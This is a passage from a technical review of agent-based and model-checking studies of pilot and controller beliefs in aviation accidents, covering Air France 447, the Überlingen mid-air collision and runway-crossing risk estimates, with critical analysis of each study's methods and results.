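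Java PathFinder would normally create a branch for every value of a random number. For a belief update with 70% certainty, that means 99 branches by Hunter and colleagues' count. Seventy of these values lead to the update and the other 29 don't, so the researchers replaced the 99 branches with two. This reduces the number of branches from 9,801 to four for two updates in a row, and from about 10²⁰ to 1,024 for ten.

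Activity durations are harder to reduce, because each one can change which event comes first. The program can try every duration between the minimum and the maximum, or the user can limit the program to a few. When rules tie, the program creates one branch for each.

### From branches to probabilities

The search produces a graph. Each node represents one combination of facts and beliefs, and each edge represents a change and is labelled with its probability. An update with 70% certainty produces two edges, labelled 0.70 and 0.30, and a tie between three workframes produces three edges, each labelled 1/3.

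Suppose an autopilot disconnects and the pilot can find out in two independent ways, from a message or a light. Each has a 30% chance of failing.

| Message | Light | Probability | Pilot's belief about the autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | correct |
| works | fails | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | correct |
| fails | works | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | correct |
| fails | fails | 0.3 × 0.3 = **9%** | wrong |

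Multiplying the chances of two failures gives the chance of both only if the failures are independent, and a pilot's successive misses often aren't. If a pilot has a 30% chance of missing the message, and a pilot who misses it also misses the light 80% of the time, the chance of missing both is 24%. The search can't reveal this dependence, so the modeller has to write it into the model.

Hunter and colleagues wrote translators that pass the graph to three established model checkers, each suited to a different kind of question:

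| Checker | What it can work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Whether something holds along every course of events | After the autopilot disconnects, does the pilot always find out eventually? |
| NuSMV | What is still possible at each point | Whenever the pilot is wrong about the mode, is there still some way to find out? |
| PRISM | How likely something is, or how long it takes | What is the chance that the pilot stays wrong for more than a minute? |

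The graph is smaller than the full search because its nodes record only facts and beliefs. In a model of a robot that helps a person at home, the search visited 7,792 program states, which the graph represented with 511 nodes and 690 edges. Building the graph and checking ten properties in SPIN took about a minute, compared with five minutes for Stocker and colleagues' earlier method of translating the whole Brahms model for SPIN.

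Leaving things out of the nodes can distort the probabilities, however. When an update fails, no fact or belief changes, so in Hunter and colleagues' example the 0.30 edge leads back to the node it came from. Taken literally, this graph gives the update another 70% chance on each pass, so the update is certain to happen eventually, even though the simulator tries it only once. To get the example's 9%, a modeller has to include something in the nodes that shows the chance has passed, such as the simulated time.

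### Searching without storing states

Java PathFinder stores the states it has visited, so if two courses of events lead to the same state, it explores what follows only once. But each stored state is a snapshot of the whole program, including every agent's workframes and thoughtframes, so a large model can fill the computer's memory. The Java simulator also supported only part of the Brahms language.

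In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues therefore adapted the Brahms simulator itself to perform a stateless search, which explores paths without keeping a list of visited states. The program follows one run to its end, goes back to the last choice with an untried option, takes that option and continues. For the message and the light, it would try works–works, works–fails, fails–works and fails–fails, in that order. It only has to remember the choices on the current path, though it can also save each finished path in a database for later analysis.

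The disadvantage of a stateless search is that it repeats work. A pilot who learns of the disconnection from the message may end up in exactly the same state as one who learns of it from the light, but the search explores the rest of the flight separately for each.

Rungta and colleagues used the method on a model of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen and found an order of events that ten ordinary simulation runs had not produced. In this model, only the durations of activities were random, and some could vary by a few hundred seconds. Each path took about 15 minutes to generate, and they estimated that generating all of them would take a few weeks. That estimate looks optimistic, because two activities with 100 possible durations each would give 10,000 combinations, which would take over 100 days at 15 minutes each unless several computers shared the work.

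They therefore tried only the minimum, median and maximum duration of each activity. This shortcut can miss a problem that occurs only within a narrow window of time. In an invented version of the MD-88 case, the captain has a task that lasts 30 to 60 seconds and then turns the vertical speed wheel. Turning the wheel cancels the altitude capture only if it happens between 50 and 56 seconds after the task began. Trying only 30, 45 and 60 seconds would miss the problem, although 7 of the 31 possible whole-second durations cause it. Ten ordinary simulation runs with random durations would have a 92% chance of finding it.

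A search that uses the shortcut is therefore exhaustive only for the durations it tries. The share of its paths that end badly is not a probability, because the shortest and longest durations count as much as the median, even if they hardly ever occur. Adding some random durations to the three fixed ones would make narrow windows easier to find but also increase the number of paths.

### A pilot who always recovers

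Hunter and colleagues' main example was Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the autopilot disconnected, probably because of ice in the airspeed probes, while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Within a minute the aircraft had climbed out of the range in which it could keep flying. It then stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

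The Brahms model consists of a pilot, the controls, the aircraft, two airspeed probes, the weather and a "stall level", a number that can rise depending on the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude. A storm can put ice on the probes, and above a certain amount of ice their readings become inaccurate. If the pilot notices that the two readings differ, he estimates the airspeed from other information, as aviation procedures prescribe. If the stall level passes a threshold, he becomes aware of it and adjusts the controls. In the simplified notation used earlier for the pilot and the autopilot, the recovery rule is:

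```
workframe adjust_for_stall      priority 2, repeats
    when I believe time < 200
         and I believe stall level > 0.5
    do   adjust for the stall
         reduce elevators by 0.04      fact 100%, belief 100%
```

The elevators are the control surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. The condition on time only limits the length of the simulation.

Java PathFinder generated 28,648 states in two and a half minutes. In all of them, the modelled pilot could correct the stall in time, and the aircraft never crashed because of faulty hardware. Hunter and colleagues conclude that an experienced pilot can recover using the other available information even when the airspeed readings are wrong.

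The search was exhaustive, but the modelled pilot had little opportunity to fail. Once he believes that the stall level is above 0.5, the rule makes him reduce the elevators with 100% certainty, so he never hesitates or pulls the nose up instead. He also becomes aware of the stall whenever the level passes the threshold. The result shows that a pilot who recognizes a stall and responds correctly will recover, if the simplified aircraft behaves enough like a real A330. Hunter and colleagues were working with aviation safety experts on versions in which the pilot's actions varied more, to study what might lead to a crash and how likely it was.

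### What the crew may have believed

Hunter and colleagues wanted to check whether pilot error, rather than the weather or a hardware failure, caused the crash, a claim they attribute to the accident report. They write that the report gave the pilot's inexperience as the cause. The BEA's conclusions are much broader. They start with the inconsistent airspeed readings and include the crew's inappropriate control inputs and failure to recognize the stall. The BEA attributes the crew's behaviour to training, cockpit displays, the design of the stall warning, cooperation between the pilots, and the industry's failure to act on earlier incidents.

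The crew's behaviour differed from the modelled pilot's at each step:

| Situation | Modelled pilot | Air France crew |
|---|---|---|
| The airspeed readings are unreliable | On noticing the mismatch, estimates the speed as the procedures prescribe | Called out the loss of airspeed but never called for the procedure |
| The aircraft is stalling | Becomes aware of it | Never mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds |
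| The stall needs correcting | Adjusts the elevators, repeatedly if necessary | Selected full thrust and pulled the nose up |

The modelled pilot's behaviour is close to what the industry expected of real crews. According to the BEA, the industry's safety model assumed that pilots would keep initial control of the flight path and quickly diagnose the loss of airspeed. Neither co-pilot had practised hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. No message on the aircraft's fault display clearly stated that the airspeed readings disagreed, so the crew read out other messages that didn't help them identify the problem.

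Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the sustained stall warning. The BEA thinks the crew may not have identified the stall warning amid the noise. Brief stall warnings just after the disconnection may also have made the warning seem unreliable. Later, whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its measurements of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled.

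The pilot who was flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced the thrust shortly before the sustained warning began, and 51 seconds after it started he said, "I have the impression we have speed", and cut the thrust to idle. The noise of the air and the shaking of the aircraft could have supported this belief, since the co-pilots' training had associated shaking with excessive speed as well as with stalls, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer, also indicated nose-up at times. The BEA also considers it possible that he believed the stall protection was still working, as Ahrenbach argued.

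The Brahms model cannot distinguish between these explanations because it leaves most of them out. It has no flight director, no competing alert and no second pilot, and its pilot never mistakes a stall for excessive speed. Hunter and colleagues deliberately included only factors that investigators had identified as important to the crash, so the earlier objection about hindsight applies to this model.

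Showing that a well-informed pilot could have recovered doesn't settle the cause either. Rushby was right to look for a fault in the MD-88's design, even though a simulated captain who always noticed "ALT" disappearing from the display would never miss his altitude. In both cases the important question is how the crew came to have a false belief, or failed to form a true one. Fouillard and colleagues' program addresses this question more directly by looking for beliefs that fit the crew's actions.

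Later work on the Brahms model moved towards the same question. Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta (2014), in *Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents*, extended a logic of time and knowledge to cover how strongly an agent believes something. In Raimondi (2015), in *Using Java Pathfinder to Reason about Agent Systems*, the property to check on Air France 447 is

EF (*actual stall* ∧ B<sub>pilot</sub><sup><0.05</sup> *actual stall*).

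EF means that some course of events leads to a state in which the rest of the formula is true. The whole formula is therefore true if, in the model, the aircraft can be stalling while the pilot's degree of belief in the stall is below 0.05. The program checks the formula directly on the graph, but Raimondi does not report the result. Even if the formula is true of the model, whether real pilots could miss a stall for the same reasons depends on how well the modeller represented what pilots see and infer.

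### Estimating risk by random simulation

An exhaustive search finds a possible accident whether it would happen once in a hundred flights or once in a billion. Someone deciding whether to allow a new procedure at an airport also needs to know how likely an accident is. Researchers at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR estimate this by Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with random choices and counting the outcomes.

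Before building a simulation, researchers using the TOPAZ method hold brainstorming sessions with pilots and controllers to identify hazards, and use interviews and incident data to decide which ones need closer study. They take the parameter values for the human agents from observation, real-time simulations and expert interviews.

Each agent has its own situation awareness, which is a set of beliefs about the other agents. In *Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation*, Bouarfa, Blom and colleagues (2013) describe three kinds. State awareness includes another aircraft's position and speed, mode awareness includes whether an alert is active, and intent awareness covers where an aircraft is going and when it should get there. Two agents can therefore have different beliefs about the same aircraft, and either or both can be wrong.

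Stroeve and Blom (2005), in *Human performance modelling for accident risk assessment of active runway crossing operation*, studied a taxiway that crosses a runway used for take-offs. One aircraft has permission to take off, and another taxis across the runway when it shouldn't. The pilots of both aircraft and a controller in the tower watch for traffic. Two automatic systems can alert the controller, one when an aircraft passes the lights marking where it must stop, and the other when an aircraft is on the runway in front of one that is taking off.

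The taxiing pilot has one of two false beliefs. He may think he is on an ordinary taxiway, with no runway ahead, or he may know about the runway but think he has permission to cross. The table gives the results for a crossing 1,000 metres from the start of the runway, in good visibility.

| | Thinks he is on an ordinary taxiway | Thinks he may cross the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation, per take-off | 3.5 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 |
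| Chance of a collision in this situation | 1.7 in 10,000 | 0.055 in 10,000 |
| Collisions per billion take-offs | **6.0** | **1.1** |

The last row is the product of the other two. Pilots who don't know about the runway are in this situation much less often, but are then about 30 times more likely to collide. They account for over 80% of the total risk because they watch less carefully for other aircraft.

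In this model, an agent's beliefs affect what it notices. The Brahms pilot, with its fixed 70% chance of detecting a change, lacks this connection. The tasks waiting for a pilot can also change his style of working, which can affect how quickly he performs them and how accurately he updates his beliefs. The false belief in this study is about the airport rather than an automated system, so a collision would not be an automation surprise. However, a modeller could use the same structure for a pilot who is wrong about the autopilot's mode.

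Multiplying the two probabilities also makes the simulation practical. At about seven collisions per billion take-offs, simulating ordinary take-offs would require around 140 million runs, on average, to produce one collision. Starting every run with a pilot who thinks he is on an ordinary taxiway reduces that to about 6,000.

### Who prevents the collision?

Stroeve and Blom then tested who contributes most to safety when the taxiing pilot doesn't know about the runway. If nobody watches for conflicts, the chance of a collision is 890 in 10,000. In the other cases, the aircraft miss each other by luck. The next table gives the chance of a collision per 10,000 when different people are watching.

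| Who is watching | Alerts working | Alerts not working |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots and the controller | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Both pilots, but not the controller | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| The taxiing pilot and the controller | 4.0 | 17 |
| The pilot taking off and the controller | 94 | 110 |

The taxiing pilot matters most by far. If he stops watching, the risk rises about 55-fold, even with everyone else watching and the alerts working. Without the controller, it rises by only about a third. In interviews, pilots and controllers had overestimated the controller's contribution because they found it hard to judge the timing of everyone's actions. In the simulation, the pilots usually see and resolve the conflict before the controller can react.

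Stroeve and Blom conclude that the alerts have almost no effect when everyone is watching. The effect is small compared with the 890 collisions that would happen if nobody watched, but the remaining risk is about 30% higher without the alerts, at 2.2 instead of 1.7. Stroeve and Blom don't give a margin of error that would show whether this difference is real. The alerts matter more when the pilot taking off isn't watching, where losing them raises the risk about fourfold, from 4.0 to 17.

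Bouarfa and colleagues ran new simulations of this kind of crossing and also found that alerts do not really reduce the risk. They present this as an example of behaviour that earlier studies, including simulations with real people, had not revealed. Their simulations assumed good visibility too. In fog, when the pilots can't see each other in time, an alert to the controller could help much more.

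The estimates also depend on the probabilities that the researchers put in. Stroeve and Blom assumed that pilots are 5.7 times less likely to miss that a runway is ahead than to cross one by mistake when they know it is there. If the first error were another five or six times rarer, the two would contribute about equally to the risk. Stroeve and Blom planned to examine such assumptions in a follow-up study by asking pilots and controllers about things they can judge more easily, such as how long a task takes.

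A traditional risk assessment lists possible chains of events and assigns a probability to each link. *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario* (Stroeve, Blom and Bakker, 2013) compared that approach with agent simulation on the same example. Bouarfa and colleagues report that such a comparison produced considerably different risk estimates. The difference does not show which estimate is right, and collisions are too rare to check either one by counting accidents at a single runway.

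Incidents are far more common. US airports reported about a thousand runway incursions a year between 2008 and 2013, according to NLR's *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation* (2016). The authorities rate an incursion's severity largely by how close the aircraft came, and they put only 1.2% in the two most serious categories. But the distance often depends on luck. If a lost pilot taxis onto a runway, the incident looks minor when no other aircraft is near and very serious when one is about to land, although the pilot made the same mistake.

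NLR proposes rating each incursion by the probability of a collision, given the situation when the incursion began. The researchers defined 169 main scenarios, which covered almost 99% of a set of more than 200 of the more serious incursions, and proposed estimating most of the probabilities by agent simulation. This would reduce the influence of hindsight, because the rating would not depend on how the incident ended. It would still require finding out what the pilots believed when they entered the runway, which incident reports don't always record. In one case, a crew correctly repeated an instruction to stop before a runway but then crossed it, and the report gives no reason.

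## The Überlingen collision as an agent model

Investigators of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen could work out much of what the people involved believed, because they had the air traffic controller's evidence and the voice recorders from both cockpits. *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) used the accident to test whether Brahms could simulate several flight crews, a control room and the automated systems that warn them.

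### One controller and two workstations

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona hit a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people aboard both aircraft died. The aircraft had been cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing routes over southern Germany, in airspace controlled by the Swiss control centre in Zurich. The most detailed account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

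Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich. One had gone to rest in a lounge, which managers had tolerated for years when traffic was light. The other controlled all of Zurich's airspace from one workstation and had to roll his chair to the next one to guide a delayed Airbus A320 towards Friedrichshafen. The Airbus was on a different radio frequency from the Tupolev and the Boeing, so its pilots sometimes called at the same time as others, and he often replied only when they repeated the call.

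Technicians were working on the centre's computers that night. About twenty minutes before the collision, they switched the controller's radar to a fallback mode. It still showed the aircraft, but without the visual version of the short-term conflict alert, which warns a controller that two aircraft will come too close. Controllers had been told in writing that they would be working in fallback mode, but neither the notice nor the system manager's briefing spelled out that they would lose the visual alert.

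Rungta and colleagues describe both the visual and the acoustic alert as under maintenance, but BFU found that the acoustic one was available. It sounds when two aircraft are within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, which at these aircraft's closing speed was about 33 seconds before the collision. That would not have helped much, because the controller had already told the Tupolev to descend by then. The visual alert should appear two minutes earlier, which would have given him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

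The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring control centres, with the controller's consent. The backup system then developed a fault, and he tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. The main lines were technically available again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody had told him he could use them. In the last 48 seconds, the control centre at Karlsruhe called three times and Friedrichshafen once, but he did not answer.

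### Opposite instructions

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft from their radio signals and works independently of controllers on the ground. It first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", which pilots should follow immediately. TCAS does not fly the aircraft. A controller normally learns of a resolution advisory only when the pilots report it by radio.

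The table follows the last 50 seconds. The beliefs in the last column are inferences from what people said and did.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened | What people believed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issued a traffic advisory in both cockpits. | The Tupolev crew had been discussing the other aircraft for over a minute and a half. They thought it was on their left and at their height. |
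| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. | He believed that this would separate the two aircraft. |
| 36 | The Tupolev started to descend. In the same second, TCAS told its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. | The Tupolev crew knew that their two instructions conflicted. The Boeing's captain believed that descending would take him clear. The controller did not know about either advisory. |
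| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction and mentioned traffic at 36,000 feet, ahead and to the right. | He seems to have believed that the Boeing was still level. It was descending, and it was on the left. The Tupolev's navigator expected it to pass beneath them. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio. | This was the first report that could have corrected the controller's belief. |
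| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. | The copilot pointed this out, but the aircraft went on descending. |

According to Flight International, the controller placed the Boeing at two o'clock when it was at about ten o'clock.

The Boeing's crew could have noticed the conflict, because they were on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could hear the controller tell it to descend. But the copilot had handed over the controls to go to the lavatory 19 seconds before that instruction. The captain was flying alone, and he received a TCAS command to descend just as the controller finished speaking.

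### Surprise or authority?

The missing visual alert is the clearest automation surprise in the case, since the controller did not expect the system to omit it. The fault was in his mental model, because he could have known that his radar was in fallback mode without knowing what that mode left out. It was therefore not a simple mode confusion. An operator may also never notice that an alert is missing. The controller had nothing to startle him, unlike the driver whose car runs straight on at a bend.

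TCAS's instruction to the Boeing is a less typical case because the controller was not operating TCAS. But his plan depended on the Boeing staying level, and TCAS told it to descend without notifying him. Pizziol and colleagues would call this a hidden transition. Clancey and colleagues describe a proposed "downlink" that would send TCAS's resolution advisories to the ground, which is the kind of remedy Pizziol and colleagues recommend.

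The Tupolev's crew had a different problem, one of authority. They had heard both instructions correctly and had to decide which to obey. Clancey and colleagues distinguish the authority to do something from the authority to order someone else to do it. A pilot has the authority to control his own aircraft, but here both a controller and a machine seemed to have the authority to give him orders.

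Clancey and colleagues write that the regulations required crews to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but BFU described the international, national and company rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the accident. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. The crew may therefore have wrongly obeyed the controller without holding any false belief about the TCAS instruction.

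Rank may have mattered too. The copilot who pointed out that TCAS said "climb" had no official function on this flight, and it was the instructor in command who answered "He is guiding us down." But the crew did respond to TCAS. Six seconds after the climb command, the pilot at the controls pulled back on the column and the descent stopped getting steeper. Clancey and colleagues take this as a sign that the crew were weighing the two instructions until the controller's second call persuaded them to follow him.

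### How the model works

The Brahms Generalized Überlingen Model simulates people and equipment separately, and the outcome emerges from their interactions. The agents include the pilots of each aircraft and the two Zurich controllers. The objects include the aircraft and their flight computers, TCAS, the radar and its displays, the conflict alert, the radios and telephones, and the controllers' flight-plan strips. The geography includes airports, control centres and the positions of the workstations, so the simulated controller takes time to move between workstations.

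The controller's distraction comes from the priorities of his workframes. Resolving a conflict between aircraft has priority 100, handling a landing flight 40, and general radar monitoring 5. A controller who is busy with the Airbus therefore stops monitoring the radar for other aircraft. After three failed phone calls, he asks an assistant for another number, and while he waits he may return to the other workstation and notice the Tupolev and the Boeing. If the other number fails too, or if the Airbus is about to start its descent, he tells the Airbus pilots to contact the tower themselves.

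By default, both controllers are present and everything works. The modellers create other scenarios by changing a simulation's initial facts and beliefs. For example, they can set the telephones to "not working" or give the Tupolev's pilots the belief that TCAS overrules the controller. Six such factors, each with two settings, give 64 combinations. TCAS is off in half of these, and whether the crew would obey it then makes no difference, so 16 of the 64 duplicate others. The modellers ran ten of the remaining 48. They also ran a version with neither controllers nor TCAS, to confirm that the aircraft would collide if nobody intervened.

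The table shows the most informative results:

| Scenario | Collision? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers, everything working | no | A controller sees the conflict before TCAS issues a traffic advisory. |
| As in the accident, but with a second controller | no | The controllers tell the Tupolev to descend early enough. |
| As in the accident, but the Tupolev's crew obey TCAS | no | The crew are already following TCAS when the controller calls. |
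| As in the accident, but without TCAS | yes | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend too late, and the Boeing stays level. |
| As in the accident | sometimes | The outcome depends on when the controller calls. |

Clancey and colleagues give one outcome for each of the first four scenarios, but activity durations vary from run to run, so a "no" may not hold for every run. They also did not test every factor separately. They write that working telephones "predictably" prevented the collision. But in the one scenario with a single controller, no visual alert and working telephones, the Tupolev's crew also obeyed TCAS, and Clancey and colleagues attribute the miss to that. The scenario therefore doesn't show whether working telephones alone would have prevented the collision.

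### Making the accident scenario realistic

The researchers then stopped comparing scenarios and ran the accident scenario 100 times; 19 runs ended in a collision. They examined ten runs closely and found some implausible events. The simulated controller noticed the conflict about two minutes earlier than the real one had. In other cases he was too busy to notice two aircraft less than ten miles apart on a screen he was looking at. His radio and telephone calls took two to four seconds, while the real ones had taken 20 to 30. TCAS issued its traffic advisory about 15 seconds too early.

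They corrected these problems using the investigators' data. They made the controller less sensitive to distant conflicts, in line with the real controller's evidence. They also adjusted the flights so that the Boeing would normally receive a TCAS instruction to descend and the Tupolev one to climb, as in the accident. The simulated controller now called whichever aircraft was further north, which was always the Tupolev.

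The pilots' emergency manoeuvres proved too complicated to model, because both crews had varied their rate of descent from second to second and nobody knew exactly why. Clancey and colleagues instead had both simulated aircraft follow the descent rates that the investigators had published. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft crossed with less than 100 feet of vertical separation.

### Ten runs of the same night

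They then analysed ten runs of the corrected model in which the aircraft were on a collision course. The starting conditions were the same each time, and only the durations of activities varied.

| When the controller called the Tupolev | Runs | What TCAS told the Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 55 seconds before the traffic advisory | 3 | climb | no collisions |
| Between the traffic advisory and the resolution advisory | 5 | descend | **2 collisions**, 3 near misses |
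| 12 to 16 seconds after the resolution advisory | 2 | descend | no collisions, with over 600 feet between the aircraft |

An early call is safe because it gives the Tupolev time to descend. In those three runs, the aircraft were already 270 to 534 feet apart vertically when TCAS issued its resolution advisory. TCAS detected that the Tupolev was descending and instructed the Boeing to climb.

A late call is safe in the model because the simulated Tupolev crew ignore TCAS and fly level until the controller calls, while the Boeing descends out of their way. Clancey and colleagues think the real crew would probably have climbed if the controller had said nothing, because more than one crew member had understood TCAS correctly.

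The dangerous period is the 15 seconds or so between the two advisories. The next table compares the accident with the five runs in which the controller called during that period.

| Run | Controller starts speaking | Tupolev's crew switch off the autopilot | Vertical distance when the aircraft cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13 s before the resolution advisory | 5 s before it | over 200 feet |
| 5 | 8 s before | at the same moment | **under 20 feet** |
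| 8 | 8 s before | at the same moment | **under 50 feet** |
| 4 | 6 s before | 5 s after it | just over 100 feet |
| 7 | 4 s before | 4 s after it | just over 100 feet |
| The accident | 7 s before | at the same moment | collision |

The worst time for the controller to call the Tupolev is about eight seconds before the resolution advisory. The controller needs several seconds to give the instruction, the crew need a moment to take manual control, and the aircraft takes about five more seconds to start losing height. The Tupolev is therefore still level when TCAS selects which aircraft should descend, even though its crew have already committed to descending. TCAS selects the Boeing, so both aircraft descend at the same time.

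A head start of five seconds is enough to prevent this. Both aircraft descended at about 30 feet per second for much of the time, so five seconds adds roughly 150 feet of vertical separation. That is still a very narrow escape, since TCAS aims for 600 feet at these altitudes. All five runs were serious failures of the system, and a few seconds and a 100-foot threshold determined which ones counted as collisions.

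### What the search added

Rungta and colleagues applied their stateless search to the same scenario, with three possible durations for each activity. Each path took about 15 minutes to compute, and about a third of the paths they generated ended in a collision.

In the accident, the controller finished dealing with the Airbus by telling its pilots to contact the tower themselves, and he did this before TCAS issued its traffic advisory. In the ten runs, he always did it after the resolution advisory. The search found new paths with the accident's order. In some of them the controller then resolved the conflict, and in others the aircraft still collided.

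Clancey and colleagues mention that ordinary simulation had also produced runs in which the controller finished with the Airbus before the traffic advisory, but they discarded those runs because a fault in Brahms ended them early. The search therefore deserves slightly less credit for finding this sequence than it first appears to.

Rungta and colleagues conclude that the Airbus was not the only cause of the accident. The paths show that finishing with the Airbus in time did not guarantee safety. But the scenario always included the Airbus, so the paths can't show how often the aircraft would have collided without it. Rungta and colleagues also blame the Swiss air traffic company for leaving nobody in charge of the control room during the maintenance. That point comes from studying the accident, since the model assumes the poor staffing.

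Every path starts with two aircraft on a collision course, a lone controller, a missing alert, telephones out of service and a crew who follow the controller over TCAS. The figure of a third is the probability of a collision under these conditions. The overall risk also depends on how often the conditions occur. If they occurred once in a million flights, a third would mean one collision in three million flights. Stroeve and Blom made this distinction explicit in their runway study by estimating the chance of the dangerous situation separately.

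The figure is unreliable even as an answer to the narrower question, because the search weights rare durations as heavily as typical ones. The other collision rates for this scenario, 19 in 100 and 2 in 10, are no better as estimates. The rate of 19 in 100 came from the version with the implausible timings, and some of those runs did not put the aircraft on a collision course.

### How well the model matches the accident

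Many of the simulated times and distances are close to the real ones:

| Measure | Ten runs | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between the aircraft at the traffic advisory | 9.43 nautical miles | 9.94 |
| Average distance at the resolution advisory | 6.96 nautical miles | 7.11 |
| Average time from the controller's call to the Tupolev's autopilot being off | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Time from the resolution advisory to a collision | 34 and 35 seconds | 36 seconds |

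This is a successful reconstruction rather than a prediction, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit this accident. Most plainly, the simulated aircraft descend at the same rates as the real ones, so they are bound to collide if they also start down at the same relative times. The model therefore can't show whether the aircraft would have missed each other if different pilots had descended a little faster or slower.

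The two-second difference in the Tupolev's response arises because a Brahms agent cannot act while it is listening, whereas the real crew switched off the autopilot while the controller was still talking. The researchers shortened the controller's message to compensate, but the simulated crew were still slightly slow. This delay matters because two seconds can separate a collision from a near miss.

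The controller's timing is a more serious weakness. The real controller noticed the conflict just after he had finished with the Airbus. The simulated controller finished with the Airbus between 36 seconds and more than two minutes after the other two aircraft had crossed. In the two runs that ended in a collision, he gave the right instruction at about the right moment, but unlike the real controller, he had not yet finished with the Airbus. The Airbus also first called much later than in reality. The real Airbus called over four and a half minutes before the traffic advisory, while the simulated one called 38 to 95 seconds before it in nine of the ten runs and after it in the other.

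One of the modellers' shortcuts may also have made the dangerous timing too common. To let the controller notice an impending collision on his screen, they had the simulated TCAS create a fact representing the conflict, which he could detect once the traffic advisory had occurred. In reality, the advisory changed nothing on his screen. The controller did not call between the two advisories in any of the first ten runs they examined. After they added this fact and made other corrections, he did so in three of the next ten runs and five of the final ten. The shortcut does not affect the explanation of why a call at that moment is dangerous, but it is a good reason not to infer from these runs how often a controller would make one.

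Finally, every "conclude" statement in this model has a certainty of 100%, so beliefs always update when the controller looks at the radar. He can be too busy to look, but he never misreads what he sees. He would never put the Boeing on the wrong side of the Tupolev, as the real controller did. The model therefore leaves out much of what earlier studies found about surprise, such as the pilots who looked at a false mode and did not react. Rungta and colleagues planned to add such errors later, and Clancey and colleagues suggest giving the controller a 50% chance of noticing a conflict.

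### What the model taught, and whether anything changed

The model mainly explains how a controller's instruction that would be safe half a minute earlier can defeat TCAS when it comes a few seconds before a resolution advisory. BFU had already concluded that the outcome was "left to chance" once both aircraft were descending, and the simulation extends this conclusion back to the controller's call. The researchers had not set out to study timing. They write that it took them a year to realize the model could provide new information about it, and that no earlier Brahms model in two decades had been so sensitive to timing.

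The runs also suggest that the collision depended on whether the controller found time to look at the other screen, not on exactly when the Airbus arrived. In the two runs that ended in a collision, the Airbus first called 94 and 85 seconds before the traffic advisory, about three minutes later than in the accident. In two other runs with very similar intervals, the controller noticed the conflict early and there was no collision.

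The researchers learned some things from building the model rather than running it. When they compared a simulation log with the investigators' timeline, they realized that the Tupolev's crew had begun descending without acknowledging the instruction, and concluded that this was why the controller repeated it. The accident report contained this information, but they needed it only when they had to specify what each person did and when.

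There seems to be no published evidence that the model changed a design or procedure. The most relevant change to TCAS began long before the model existed. BFU reports that, before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that would have let TCAS reverse its advice. According to a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, the modification would have produced enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed command. TCAS version 7.1 includes a form of this reversal logic. Airlines were still installing that version in 2012, the year before Clancey and colleagues published their model.

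The rule about whom to obey has also become clearer. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, from a website for pilots, notes that the international aviation authority now agrees that TCAS comes before the controller when a crew receives instructions from both. The controller still needs to find out what TCAS has instructed the crew to do.

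## Machines that estimate what their operator believes

Analysts run most of the models described so far before a design goes into use or after an accident. A machine can also run a model of its operator while it is working, to head off a surprise that is about to happen. In the lane-keeping example, the car has access to the actual mode *m*(t) but not to *b*(t), the mode the driver believes it to be in. It needs an estimate of *b*(t), and then repeats four steps:

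1. update the estimate from what the driver has done and probably seen
2. predict what a driver with that belief expects the car to do next
3. compare this with what the car is about to do
4. if the two differ, explain, alert the driver, or change how much of the driving the car does.

Suppose a camera tracks the driver's eyes. If the driver was checking a mirror when the icon turned grey, the estimate stays at "on", and the car chimes before the bend begins. If the driver looked at the icon, the car stays silent. This would be a mistake if the driver looked without taking anything in, as many of the 747 pilots did.

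### When a robot should explain itself

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, first asked 33 people, all from universities, when they would want an explanation of a robot's actions. The participants saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read short descriptions of chores in which it did something unexpected. For each chore, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

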